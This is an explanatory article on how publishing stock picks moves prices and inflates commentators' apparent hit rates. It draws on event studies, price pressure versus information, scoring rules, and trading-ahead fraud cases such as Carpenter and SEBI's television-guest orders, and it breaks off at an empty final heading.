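# The announcement effect in market commentary: how stock picks can look accurate without predicting anything

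## How publishing a stock pick can make it look correct

The announcement effect is the change in a stock's price caused by publishing a recommendation. Newspaper columnists, television hosts and people with large social media followings recommend stocks to the public, some of the public buys them, and the price goes up. Economists have documented such rises since at least the late 1970s, but they disagree about the cause. The recommendation may have given investors accurate information about the company, the followers' buying may have pushed the price up temporarily, or both. Whatever the cause, the common practice of counting a pick as correct if the stock rises from its price before publication also counts the rise that the pick itself produced.

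### From the last close to the next morning's open

During the months of 2005 and 2006 studied in *Market Madness?* (Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams, 2009), *Mad Money*, a stock-picking show on the American business channel CNBC, aired at 6 PM Eastern time, two hours after the New York Stock Exchange closed. In an invented example, a small company's shares close at $20.00, and the host then tells the audience to buy them. Some viewers look the company up. *Does the Mad Money Show cause investors to go madly attentive?* (Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari, 2021) found that the show's recommendations affect both searches of the US securities regulator's database of company filings and posts on Stocktwits, a social network for investors. Other viewers place orders. Electronic markets keep trading after the exchange closes, so the first buyers can trade that evening, and the price starts to climb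 while the show is still on the air. Everyone else waits until morning, when the first trade on the exchange takes place at $20.70.

Engelberg and colleagues measure this step with the overnight return:

overnight return = (opening price on day t+1 − closing price on day t) ÷ closing price on day t

Here t is the day of the recommendation. A return is the gain or loss over a period as a percentage of the price at its start. The invented stock has an overnight return of 0.70 ÷ 20.00, or 3.5%.

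Some of that may have nothing to do with the show. If good economic news overnight led shares of similar companies to open 0.5% higher, this stock would probably have opened about 0.5% higher too. Those similar companies are the benchmark. The stock's abnormal return, 3% in this case, is its actual return minus the return expected from the benchmark. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, defines the expected return as the one predicted without knowing that the event took place, and describes how to estimate it from the stock's own past average return, its past relation to the whole market, or the returns of companies of similar size. For *Mad Money*, Engelberg and colleagues used stocks of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to market value as the benchmark, and found an average abnormal overnight return of a little over 3%.

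One stock's move on one night is poor evidence of anything, because stocks move for all sorts of reasons. An event study therefore lines up many events by date, labels the day of each one day 0, and averages the abnormal returns around it. The sum of the abnormal returns over a stated number of days is the cumulative abnormal return. MacKinlay's demonstration uses 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. On the day of a better-than-expected announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.965%, which nobody would notice in one stock but which was more than nine times its standard error (the usual margin for chance in an average). Averaging cancels out chance movements in individual stocks but keeps everything the events have in common. If a host always recommends companies on a day when they have just reported good news, the average will include the effect of the news as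 well as that of the recommendation.

In the invented example, the stock closes the next afternoon at $20.60, and similar stocks have not moved since the morning. A scorer who starts from the last close before the show records a rise of 3%, or 2.5% after subtracting the benchmark, and marks the pick correct, but a viewer who bought at the open has lost about half a percent.

The hit rate is the share of picks that moved in the predicted direction or beat a benchmark over a stated period. It depends on the starting price, the price from which the scorer begins to count. Value Line, an investment survey, ranked stocks from 1 (best) to 5 and published its rankings on Fridays. *Professional Stock Analysts' Recommendations* (Walker and Hatfield, 1996) describes a 1983 study in which trading frequently on these rankings earned significant abnormal returns, even after trading costs, when returns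 were calculated from Friday's closing prices. The returns on the top-ranked stocks were significantly lower when calculated from the following Monday's prices.

### Splitting the first jump

The first jump, J, is the abnormal return from the last close before publication to the first opening price after it. It has two possible parts.

J = I + P

I is the information effect, the lasting part of the price change, which occurs because the recommendation gave the market true information about the company's value. P is price pressure, a temporary change caused by a surge of buying, not by news about the company. If viewers buy because they wrongly believe the host knows something, the effect of their buying belongs in P. P disappears when the surge ends and other investors sell at the inflated price. Researchers call that later loss a reversal.

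When a stock opens 3% higher after a pick is published, the opening price doesn't show how much of the rise came from solid analysis and how much from enthusiasm. One way to separate them is to see how much of the rise lasts. Barber and Loeffler (1993), in *The "Dartboard" Column*, did this for analysts' picks in a monthly *Wall Street Journal* column. The picks had an average abnormal return of 4% over the two days after publication, on about double the normal trading volume, and lost part of that gain within 25 trading days. Barber and Loeffler concluded that both analysis and enthusiasm contributed to the rise.

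Nobody knows in advance how long to wait for P to fade. The published version of *Market Madness?* describes a reversal over the next few months. A researcher who measures the price after a few weeks may mistake some of the remaining pressure for information, but after a much longer wait, half a year of unrelated company news will obscure a jump of a few percent.

### Three questions that get confused

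Whether the price moved as predicted, whether the pick contained information, and whether a follower could have profited are separate questions, though people often treat a yes to one as a yes to all three. Publishing a pick can itself move the price, so the price can move as predicted even if the pick contained no information and followers could not have profited.

Consider three invented picks, each of which opens 3% higher. One is pure information (I = 3, P = 0), one is a mixture (I = 2, P = 1), and one is pure pressure (I = 0, P = 3). A scorer who starts from the last close sees three identical successes the next morning. Now consider a follower who buys each of them at the open and holds until the pressure has gone. This follower has paid for the whole jump and gets to keep only the lasting part:

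I − J = I − (I + P) = −P

The follower's average return doesn't depend on I, because the opening price already includes the commentator's research. Before trading costs, the follower on average breaks even on the well-informed pick, loses about 1% on the mixture and loses about 3% on the empty one. A pick can therefore contain information and still lose money for people who act on it after the jump.

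This assumes that the market takes in all of the information overnight. If investors are slow to digest a good analysis, the price will keep rising after the open and late buyers will share in the gain. The size of the jump therefore can't show whether followers profit, and answering that question requires separate data.

Walker and Hatfield measured the announcement effect separately from later performance. They studied 329 recommendations by brokerage analysts that *USA Today* printed between 1988 and 1990 and found an announcement effect of about 4% for the positive ones. They then measured the stocks' performance over roughly the following year using alpha, the average return left over after allowing for known sources of return such as market risk. For stocks rated a plain "buy", alpha was about 0.32% a month for an investor who somehow bought at the start of the month of publication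 and about −0.22% a month for one who bought at the start of the next month. Neither number is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign is only suggestive. Looking at all the rating categories together, Walker and Hatfield judged that analysts do identify mispriced stocks but that individual readers mostly cannot profit from the recommendations.

A *USA Today* employee told Walker and Hatfield that the newspaper printed only recommendations that had affected the stock's price, so the 4% comes from a sample that excluded picks with no effect. Their returns also leave out commissions. They cite a textbook estimate that buying 200 shares at $26 through a full-service broker in the early 1990s cost about $135. That is 2.6% of the purchase, so the commission on buying alone could take most of a follower's 3% edge.

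### A commentator who picks at random

The following example illustrates how good a commentator with no knowledge can look. The numbers are round and chosen to be roughly realistic.

Suppose a commentator picks companies at random and recommends them on television. The stocks' daily abnormal returns follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5%, so a stock finishes within 2.5% of its benchmark on about two days in three. (MacKinlay uses 2% for a one-day window. Small companies, which television hosts often favour, tend to swing more.) Publication adds 3% to the price before the next open.

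Scored over one day from the previous close, a pick's abnormal return is 3% plus that day's random swing. The pick counts as a hit unless the swing is worse than −3%, which is 3 ÷ 2.5 = 1.2 standard deviations below zero. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations:

hit rate = Φ(3 ÷ 2.5) = Φ(1.2) ≈ 88%

If the pick is scored from the next open, the starting price already includes the 3% move. Only the random swing is left, so the hit rate is Φ(0) = 50% if none of the pressure reverses during that first day.

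If the daily random swings are independent, their variances add, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days. Over 20 trading days it reaches 2.5% × √20 ≈ 11.2%. Suppose one percentage point of the jump has reversed by then, leaving two.

hit rate from the previous close = Φ(2 ÷ 11.2) = Φ(0.18) ≈ 57%

The follower who bought at the open is on average one point down, which gives Φ(−1 ÷ 11.2) = Φ(−0.09), or about 46%.

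| Starting price | Hit rate after 1 day | Hit rate after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Last close before publication | 88% | 57% |
| First open after publication | 50% | 46% |

Most of the fall from 88% to 57% comes from the extra noise rather than the reversal. If the stock had kept all three points of the jump, the 20-day hit rate would still be only Φ(3 ÷ 11.2), or about 61%. A longer scoring period therefore dilutes the announcement effect without removing it, and dilutes real skill in the same way. The 57% may mislead readers more than the 88%, which would make them suspicious, because it is about what one might hope for from a competent professional.

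Because the names were drawn from a hat, I is zero in this example and the whole jump is P. The two percentage points that remain on day 20 are pressure that has not yet faded. A scorer who treated day 20 as the long run would mistake that 2% for insight.

These figures depend on how large the jump is relative to the stock's ordinary swings. For a large company whose price moves only 0.5% on publication, the one-day hit rate from the previous close would be Φ(0.5 ÷ 2.5), or 58%. The 50% baseline is also approximate. MacKinlay warns that daily abnormal returns can be skewed, in which case a stock with an average abnormal return of zero may not beat its benchmark exactly half the time.

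### Luck, rising markets and selective memory

Stock-pickers can also look better than their picks deserve for more familiar reasons, but the usual corrections for those do not remove the announcement effect.

Luck becomes a less likely explanation for a high hit rate as the number of picks grows. If the random commentator makes fifty picks, each scored over one day from the next open, the expected number of hits is 25, and the chance of 44 or more is about one in 60 million. If the picks are scored from the previous close, the expected number is 44, and another fifty picks would probably produce about 44 more. A statistical test would correctly rule out luck as the explanation for this record, but that would not show that the commentator had skill.

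A rising market makes nearly every "buy" look good, so a pick's return needs to be compared with a benchmark's. Walker and Hatfield discuss a tally in which the 1993 picks of 12 out of 16 brokerage firms beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, while only 9 of the 16 beat the broader Wilshire 5000. If each firm had an even chance of beating the index, 12 or more would succeed about 4% of the time and 9 or more about 40% of the time, so whether the firms look talented depends on the choice of index. Even an ideal benchmark doesn't remove the announcement effect, because the recommendation draws buyers to the stock and not to the benchmark.

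Selective memory distorts a track record by leaving some forecasts out of the count. A commenter on the forum post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes a legendary scam that does this systematically. The swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a stock will rise and half that it will fall, then drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten rounds, one person has seen ten correct calls in a row and may pay a lot for an eleventh. A complete list of the letters would expose the trick, but the random commentator's picks still score 88% when measured from the previous close, even with every failure included.

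### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

The announcement effect is a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton coined in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton defined it as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, and depositors ruin it by withdrawing their money. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, he pointed out, does not affect the comet. He also noticed that the prophet will afterwards cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. A commentator does the same by citing a hit rate measured from the previous close.

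The parallel is imperfect in one respect, because Merton's bank fails, whereas viewers who bid up a recommended stock change only its price and not how much the company sells. Their buying can fulfil the prediction "This stock will be higher tomorrow", but it makes the claim "This company is worth more than its price" slightly less true, because it raises the price without raising the company's worth. In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy fail. A stock tip can be self-fulfilling for a scorer who starts at $20.00 and, at the same time, closer to suicidal for a viewer who pays $20.70.

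Six years later, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) argued in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a forecaster could allow for people's reactions and still publish a correct forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out the reasoning in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If f is the published forecast and R(f) is the outcome once people have reacted to it, a correct public forecast is a number f* for which R(f*) = f*. At least one such number exists if R is continuous and bounded. Suppose a stock would rise 1% by morning without a published forecast, and each percentage point of published forecast brings in enough buyers to add half a point. Then R(f) = 1 + 0.5f. A forecast of 1% would be correct if kept private, but publishing it produces a rise of 1.5%. Publishing a forecast of 2% produces a rise of exactly 2%.

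To find that number in practice, the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react, including how far they believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera regards this as a stringent demand. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

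A stock commentator has a far easier task because a hit rate usually measures only direction. If a stock would not have moved on its own and R(f) = 0.5f, every positive forecast is twice the actual return but still counts as a hit. Palacio-Vera argues that events can confirm a false prediction when expectations fulfil themselves, which matters to anyone who tests a theory by its predictions. A viewer who finds the host's reasons convincing, buys the stock, and sees a higher price the next morning may have learned only that other viewers bought it too.

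## The view that followers' buying causes the rise

Some economists think a stock rises after a recommendation mainly because many people hear the company's name at the same time. Some of them buy, too few owners want to sell at the old price, and the price rises until enough do. In the terms used above, J is mostly P. For this to happen, the attention has to bring in more buying than selling, and the extra orders have to be large compared with normal trading in the stock. Better-informed traders must also fail to push the price back down immediately.

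### Why attention brings in more buyers than sellers

*All That Glitters* (Barber and Odean, 2008) argues that buying and selling are very different decisions for ordinary investors, although many financial models treat them as symmetrical. Someone looking for a stock to buy can't rank thousands of candidates, so they tend to consider only those they have recently noticed. They then choose among those according to personal taste.

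Selling involves much less searching, because most people sell only what they already own. In Barber and Odean's records of 78,000 households at a large American discount broker from 1991 to 1996, the average household with stocks held 4.3 of them, and the median was 2.61. Investors can also bet against a stock they don't own by selling borrowed shares, but only 0.29% of positions in these accounts were short.

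Mentioning a stock can attract far more buyers than sellers even if it persuades few investors. Suppose 100,000 investors hear a stock mentioned, and each owns four of the 4,000 stocks on the market, spread evenly. About 100 of them already own this one. If the mention leads 1% of the others to buy, there are 999 buyers, but only 100 sellers even if every owner sells.

Barber and Odean tested the idea using three signs that a stock had caught people's attention: unusually heavy trading, a large price move the day before, and an appearance in that day's news. Customers of the discount broker made nearly twice as many purchases as sales among the 5% of stocks with the most unusual volume, compared with a ratio of about 1.2 across all their trades. The ratio was also nearly two to one for the stocks with the worst returns the day before, which is hard to attribute to good news about the companies.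 Professional money managers showed the weakest tendency to buy stocks that were attracting attention.

None of these signs measures attention directly, and other things could produce the same pattern. Barber and Odean cite a 1992 study by Lee, who found that people placing small orders were net buyers after both good and bad earnings surprises. Lee suggested that the surprises might have drawn investors' attention, but also that retail brokers, who recommend buying more often than selling, might have telephoned their clients around those dates.

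Television mentions more closely resemble stock picks. Busse and Green (2002) found that trading in a stock rose nearly fivefold in the minutes after the presenter Maria Bartiromo mentioned it on CNBC, though trading volume doesn't identify the buyers. If followers' buying causes the rise, "sell" recommendations should have less effect than "buy" recommendations, because few viewers own the stock. The published version of *Market Madness?* by Engelberg and colleagues does report weak price effects for "sell" recommendations.

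### Why small stocks jump furthest

Only a limited number of shares are for sale near the current price at any moment. Once buyers have taken those, the next buyer has to pay more. A few hundred thousand dollars of extra buy orders will barely move the share price of a giant company, but in a thinly traded stock they can use up the offers at one price after another.

For *Mad Money*, Engelberg and colleagues measured how thinly each stock traded with a formula from Amihud (2002):

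illiquidity = average of (size of the day's return ÷ dollars traded that day)

They took the average over the 30 trading days ending five days before the recommendation. A stock that typically moves 2% on $1 million of trading scores 2% per million dollars. One that moves 1% on $200 million scores 0.005%. These scores don't measure the effect of an extra order exactly, because much of a stock's daily movement comes from news rather than orders. If they did, $1.5 million of buying by viewers would raise the first stock by 3% and the second by less than 0.01%, which gives an idea of how much the same audience's effect can vary between stocks.

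The average abnormal overnight return was 6.69% for recommended companies in the smallest size group and 0.67% for those in the largest. Engelberg and colleagues found that illiquid stocks also jumped more, even after they controlled for company size. Both results fit the buying-pressure explanation, but the size result is weaker evidence than it looks, because fewer analysts follow small companies and a well-researched recommendation could also give the market more information about them.

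### Why professionals don't correct the price at once

Suppose a stock worth $20.00 opens at $20.70 because television viewers want it. A professional who realises this could sell the stock short, pushing the price back towards $20.00 and making a profit if it got there. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explained that professionals may hold back because the price can rise further before it falls. A fund manager who is losing money may have to close the position before the price falls, especially if clients see the losses and withdraw their money.

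The random commentator's picks show how large this risk is. A follower who bought them at the open lost 1% on average over 20 trading days but made money 46% of the time. A trader who sold them short at the open would therefore have lost money 46% of the time, even before costs.

If a trader shorts 100 such picks and their swings are independent, the standard deviation of the average return falls from 11.2% to about 1.1%, and the chance of losing money overall falls to about 19%. Risk alone therefore shouldn't deter a patient fund with plenty of capital. Costs are a bigger obstacle because the trader pays them on every pick. An expected gain of 1% has to cover the fee for borrowing the shares, commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. Engelberg and colleagues found that the stocks with the largest overnight jumps also tended to be the most expensive to borrow. They also found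 larger jumps in stocks with more company-specific volatility, which makes a short position hard to hedge.

Some professionals try to profit from the surge rather than trade against it. Barber and Odean describe a 2004 study by Seasholes and Wu of the Shanghai Stock Exchange, which limited how far a stock could rise in one day. When a stock hit that limit, individual investors became net buyers the next day, and the price returned to its earlier level within ten trading days. A small group of professionals anticipated the surge and profited at the individuals' expense.

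### EntreMed and the old news that raised its share price

On Sunday, 3 May 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article about experimental drugs that had eliminated tumours in mice. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Maryland, was developing the drugs. Its shares had closed at about $12 on Friday, and on Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52. According to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998), the 330% rise added $509 million to the company's market value in a day.

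Huberman and Regev (2001), in *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer*, pointed out that the article contained no new information. *Nature* and popular newspapers, including the *New York Times* itself, had reported the potential breakthrough more than five months earlier. At the time, EntreMed's chief financial officer similarly attributed the jump to more people knowing about the research, not to new findings (*EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, Los Angeles Times).

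When *Nature* published the results in November 1997, EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25, a gain of a little over $3. The front-page article added almost $40, about twelve times as much, although investors could already have read about the research. The article's prominence may have shown investors that serious journalists thought the work important, but it is hard to believe that this information was worth half a billion dollars.

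However, this case is hard to fit into the simple split between I and P. Anyone who bought at $85 had lost 39% by the end of the day, but EntreMed kept closing above $30 for the next three weeks, and Huberman and Regev describe the rise as permanent. A researcher who counted whatever rise remained after three weeks as information would have attributed at least $18 a share to information in the article.

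An argument by Miller (1977), which Barber and Odean discuss, explains how attention could have a lasting effect. A stock's owners tend to be the people most optimistic about it. If short selling is difficult, pessimists who don't own the stock have little influence on its price. Publicity adds potential buyers, some of them very optimistic, and the price can stay high for as long as they want to keep their shares. A reversal is therefore good evidence of buying pressure, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the recommendation contained information. This also makes the view harder to refute, since its supporters can explain both a price that falls back and one that doesn't.

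### How a following can grow on its own results

A commentator whose picks rise looks skilful and attracts followers. More followers then buy the next pick, which makes its price jump further and improves the commentator's record, even if the commentator has learned nothing about the companies.

Suppose the jump is proportional to the number of followers and starts at 0.5%. As before, the stocks' daily swings have a standard deviation of 2.5%, and the public scores each pick by its one-day change from the previous close. The number of followers grows by 3% after each hit and shrinks by 3% after each miss.

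| Jump on publication | One-day hit rate from the previous close | Approximate number of picks until the jump doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 58% | 106 |
| 1% | 66% | 55 |
| 2% | 79% | 32 |

If the public scored from the next open instead, the hit rate would stay at 50% and the following would on average stop growing.

Real audiences eventually stop growing too, and followers who lose money may leave, but they might take a long time to notice. The follower in the earlier example made money on 46% of picks over 20 days, and it would take roughly 600 picks to distinguish that rate clearly from chance. Meanwhile, the follower keeps hearing that the commentator is usually right.

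The evidence is better for parts of this loop than for the whole. Engelberg and colleagues found larger price jumps when more wealthy households were watching *Mad Money*, which supports the step from audience to price. The *Wall Street Journal*'s stock-picking contest invited winning analysts back, which illustrates the step from a good record to a bigger platform. Neither shows a commentator's following growing because of price jumps that the following caused.

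### What a commentator gains by naming small stocks

Commentators can improve a short-run hit rate simply by choosing stocks that their audience can move. Take the average jumps for *Mad Money*'s smallest and largest companies, and assume daily swings of 4% for a small stock and 1.5% for a large one. Scored over one day from the previous close, the hit rates are:

small company: Φ(6.69 ÷ 4) ≈ 95%

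large company: Φ(0.67 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 67%

A commentator who knows nothing about either company gains 28 percentage points in apparent accuracy by naming the small one. After 20 days, if none of the jump has reversed, the advantage shrinks to about 11 points (65% against 54%).

Commentators don't necessarily choose small companies for this reason. Engelberg and colleagues concluded that *Mad Money*'s host, Jim Cramer, preferred small, fast-growing companies, and nearly a third of his recommendations fell in the smallest of five size groups. But they set the boundaries of those groups using only companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Smaller companies are more common on other American exchanges, so well over a fifth of a random selection from the whole market would also fall in the smallest group. Someone can also like small companies for ordinary reasons, such as thinking other investors have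 overlooked them.

A better scoring system may not solve the problem. Forecasting researchers use proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One of the best known is the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is 60% whatever anyone forecasts, reporting 60% gives the lowest expected penalty.

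Now suppose that the forecast affects the outcome. A commentator publishes a probability p that a stock will rise tomorrow, and a more confident forecast brings in more buyers, so the actual probability is q = 0.3 + 0.5p. Publishing 60% produces a probability of exactly 60%. That is the honest forecast, the equivalent of f* in the previous section. But the expected penalty is now:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.30 − 0.10p

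The expected penalty keeps falling as p rises. It is 0.24 for an honest forecast of 60% but only 0.20 for a forecast of 100%, even though the stock will then rise just 80% of the time. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate but the outcome easier to predict, and in this example the second effect is larger.

In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) proved that when forecasts influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is published. For yes-or-no questions where the forecaster's influence is limited, they showed how to design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring report as close as desired to the honest one. No scoring rule can guarantee this when there are three or more possible outcomes.

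Even a perfect rule would only get the commentator to forecast honestly. In the example, half of the 60% comes from followers responding to the forecast, so an accurate probability wouldn't show that the commentator knew anything about the company.

### Trading before the recommendation appears

If publishing a stock pick reliably raises the stock's price, someone who knows beforehand what will be published and when can buy first and sell to the followers. Court and regulatory records describe people who did this or are accused of it.

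The best-known American case involved R. Foster Winans, who co-wrote the *Wall Street Journal* column "Heard on the Street". According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), Winans agreed in October 1983 to tell two stockbrokers what would be in the column and when it would run. Over four months, they traded ahead of about 27 columns and made net profits of about $690,000. The columns contained no inside information from the companies, and the trial court did not find that Winans had altered any of them to make the trades more profitable. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the convictions for mail and wire fraud. It split evenly on the securities fraud convictions, which left them in place.

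The brokers needed to know only that other people would act on the columns, not whether the columns were right about the companies. Their profits are strong evidence of an announcement effect, but they don't show what caused it. Someone who buys before publication and sells after the jump earns all of J, whether the jump comes from good analysis or from enthusiastic readers.

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), has brought several similar cases over recommendations on television. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI Order in the matter of trading based on the stock recommendations* (2025) contains SEBI's final order on guests of the channel Zee Business, including the times of individual trades. On 25 August 2022, a trader bought futures on the Indian company Balrampur Chini between 10:35 and 10:40 a.m. at an average price of 360.93 rupees.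 The trader placed an order to sell seconds before a guest recommended the stock at about 10:42. The trader sold everything within two seconds, starting at 10:42:14, at 364.00 rupees, a gain of about 0.85% in seven minutes.

SEBI put the total gains from the scheme at 74.1 million rupees. In its final order of 28 July 2025, it found that one trader and three firms had committed fraud. It barred them from the market for two years, counting from February 2024, and fined them 40 million rupees in total. Ten other parties, including four of the five guest experts, had already settled without admitting or denying the allegations. SEBI closed its case against the fifth guest, Himanshu Gupta, without a penalty.

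Hemant Ghai, who co-hosted the programme *Stock 20-20* on CNBC Awaaz, also settled. SEBI alleged that he had told others his recommendations in advance and that they had traded on them. SEBI's *Settlement Order in the matter of trading activities of certain entities*, dated 9 December 2025, records that he paid 14.56 million rupees without admitting or denying its findings. The settlement ended the proceedings against him without a ruling on whether the allegations were true.

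SEBI goes further in its accusations against Sanjiv Bhasin, a frequent guest on Indian business channels, alleging that he traded against his own advice. On 17 June 2025, it barred him and 11 others from the market and ordered them to hand over 113.7 million rupees (about $1.3 million) in alleged gains, as The Week's *Sebi bans media guest expert Sanjiv Bhasin 11 others* (2025) reported. Value Research's *The TV expert was selling you his shares* describes one of the alleged trades. On the morning of 11 January 2022, Bhasin told a dealer to buy futures on L&T Technology Services. At 1:33 p.m. he recommended the company on television as a long-term purchase, and at 1:36 p.m. he told the dealer to sell.

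If that account is accurate, it reveals more than the profits alone, since someone who believed the long-term case had a reason to hold for longer than three minutes. But SEBI's order is interim and was issued before Bhasin had a chance to respond. His lawyer told the appeal tribunal that, even on SEBI's figures, his personal profit was at most 6.275 million rupees. SEBI's lawyer replied that Bhasin had admitted under oath to being the mastermind of the scheme. The tribunal did not decide who was right. On 1 August 2025, it released his accounts in return for a deposit of 10 million rupees and told SEBI to finish the case as quickly as possible (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI directions in reference to SAT order*, 2025). The case was still open when Value Research described it.

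Trading ahead can also lead a scorer who measures from the last trade before the broadcast to underestimate how much the recommendation moved the price. Early buyers push the stock up before the broadcast, so that last price may already include part of the recommendation's effect. When they sell a few minutes later, they supply shares to the followers and limit the jump in price.

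## The view that the rise reflects information

A stock may also rise after a recommendation because investors have learned something true about the company. In that case J is mostly I, and a scorer is right to credit the commentator for the first jump. The price should rise as soon as people hear the recommendation, and on average it should stay up.

### Why a good recommendation should raise the price

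Research is expensive. An analyst can spend weeks reading a company's accounts and questioning its customers, and few investors could do the same for every stock they might buy. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices can't already reflect everything such research would uncover, because then nobody could earn back the cost of the research and nobody would do it. An analyst who publishes a recommendation therefore gives away some information that the price doesn't yet reflect.

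Suppose a share costs $20.00, and investors think it equally likely to be worth $22 or $18. An analyst who is right 60% of the time recommends it. Its expected value is now:

0.6 × $22 + 0.4 × $18 = $20.40

Suppose an analyst who is right 60% of the time recommends a stock trading at $20.00. If the stock is worth $22 when the analyst is right and $18 when the analyst is wrong, its average value is $20.40, so the price should rise by 2%. It can do so with hardly any trading, because owners who have heard the recommendation will no longer sell for $20.00. Four in ten of these picks will turn out to be worth only $18, but the average value is still $20.40, so there is no reversal on average. If the analyst were right 55% of the time, the price should rise by only 1%.

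Investors may know so little about a small company that its shares seem equally likely to be worth $24 or $16. An analyst who is right 60% of the time should move the price by 4%, so the large jumps in *Mad Money*'s smallest companies fit this view too. The two views differ more clearly about what happens after the jump and about "sell" recommendations. If analysts' opinions contain information, a "sell" should lower the price even if few of the people who hear it own the stock.

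### Second-hand opinions in the Wall Street Journal

"Heard on the Street", the column that Winans later co-wrote, reported opinions of companies that stock analysts had already given to their clients. In *Stock Prices and the Publication of Second-Hand Information*, Lloyd-Davies and Canes (1978) found that the column still moved prices, and that the effect did not reverse within 20 trading days. They inferred that analysts give their clients valuable information, and that prices don't always adjust fully when the clients receive it.

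How strongly this supports the information view depends on who already knew what the columns reported. If only the clients knew, the columns gave everyone else new information, and a lasting rise would be expected. But *The value of columnists' stock recommendations* (Palmon, Sudit and Yezegel, 2009) describes the columns, which date from 1970 and 1971, as repeating news that was already public. If so, they were more like the front-page article about EntreMed, which raised the share price for weeks without giving investors any new information.

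Twenty trading days is also a short time in which to look for a reversal. In the earlier example, the random commentator's picks still had two-thirds of their jump after 20 days, although the whole jump came from price pressure. According to Palmon and colleagues, most later studies of columns did find a slow reversal within 20 to 25 days. Albert and Smaby's study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s stock-picking contest is an exception.

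Palmon and colleagues examined 2,503 "buy" recommendations in *Business Week*, *Forbes* and *Fortune* from 2000 to 2003. Readers who followed the recommendations would not have consistently earned abnormal returns in the long run. Prices reacted more to recommendations that mentioned the company's managers or a merger rumour, so readers were apparently responding to what the columnist wrote and not just to the company's name. But a merger rumour can excite readers as well as inform them.

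### What happened after brokerage analysts changed their ratings

Brokerage analysts provide stronger evidence. Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new recommendations from major American brokerage firms between 1989 and 1991. Prices moved sharply when the recommendations came out, although few of them coincided with public news or revealed previously unavailable facts. Any information in them was mostly the analysts' interpretation of facts that others could have looked up.

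Prices then kept moving in the same direction. Womack found that stocks with new "buy" recommendations gained another 2.4% on average over about a month, and stocks with new "sell" recommendations lost another 9.1% over six months.

If the market takes in one part of the information, I₁, overnight and the rest, I₂, later, the follower's return calculated earlier becomes:

(I₁ + I₂) − (I₁ + P) = I₂ − P

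The 2.4% drift after "buy" recommendations means information still reaching the price outweighed any pressure that faded during the month. But slow followers could also have kept raising the price for a few weeks, so this result is not decisive. Six months of losses after "sell" recommendations are much harder to explain by a burst of attention.

Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2001), in *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?*, also found strong reactions to bad news from analysts. Over three days, a stock lost 2.2% against the market when an analyst cut it from "strong buy" to "hold", and gained 1.5% when an analyst raised it from "hold" to "strong buy". Analysts seldom criticise the companies they cover, and only 5.7% of the recommendations were "sells", against 47.1% "buys", so a negative opinion may carry more information than a positive one. But brokerages also advise large institutions,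 which own far more stocks than a typical television viewer, and selling pressure may have caused some of the fall.

### What trading costs did to the profits

Barber and colleagues tested whether an investor could have profited from analysts' recommendations. Using more than 360,000 recommendations from 1985 to 1996, they sorted stocks into five portfolios by average rating and updated the portfolios every day. They assumed the investor traded at the close on the day a rating changed, which excludes most of the announcement effect because the price has usually moved by then.

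The best-rated stocks earned an average abnormal return of 4.13% a year, and the worst-rated ones averaged -4.91%. The abnormal return on the best-rated stocks fell to about 2% a year for an investor who acted a week late and about 1% for one who acted a month late. Neither figure is reliably different from zero. The worst-rated stocks still had an abnormal return of about -4% a year after a week's delay.

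To keep up with the ratings, the investor had to replace the portfolio of best-rated stocks more than four and a half times a year. Barber and colleagues estimated the cost of buying and selling a stock at 1.31% of its value:

cost = 458% × 1.31% ≈ 6.0% a year

return after costs = 4.13% − 6.00% ≈ −1.9% a year

Small companies had the largest abnormal returns, at 6.9% a year for the best-rated ones, but their shares were so expensive to trade that an investor would have lost about 4% a year on them. Among the few hundred largest companies, the best-rated stocks did not reliably beat the worst-rated ones even before trading costs.

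This is a problem for investors who follow the ratings, but it doesn't undermine the idea that analysts know something. Barber and colleagues point out that investors who were going to trade anyway would have paid the costs regardless, and would have done better by buying well-rated stocks and selling badly rated ones.

The drift may since have disappeared. Gocek (2016), in *Can Analysts Pick Stocks for the Long-Run?*, summarises research that could not distinguish the drift after analysts' rating changes from zero between 2003 and 2010. The researchers proposed changes in trading costs as a main explanation. If cheaper trading lets professionals act on a new rating at once, I₂ shrinks and the first jump contains all the information. That would fit the information view, but the drift would also disappear if the ratings had stopped containing anything useful.

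### The report behind the rating

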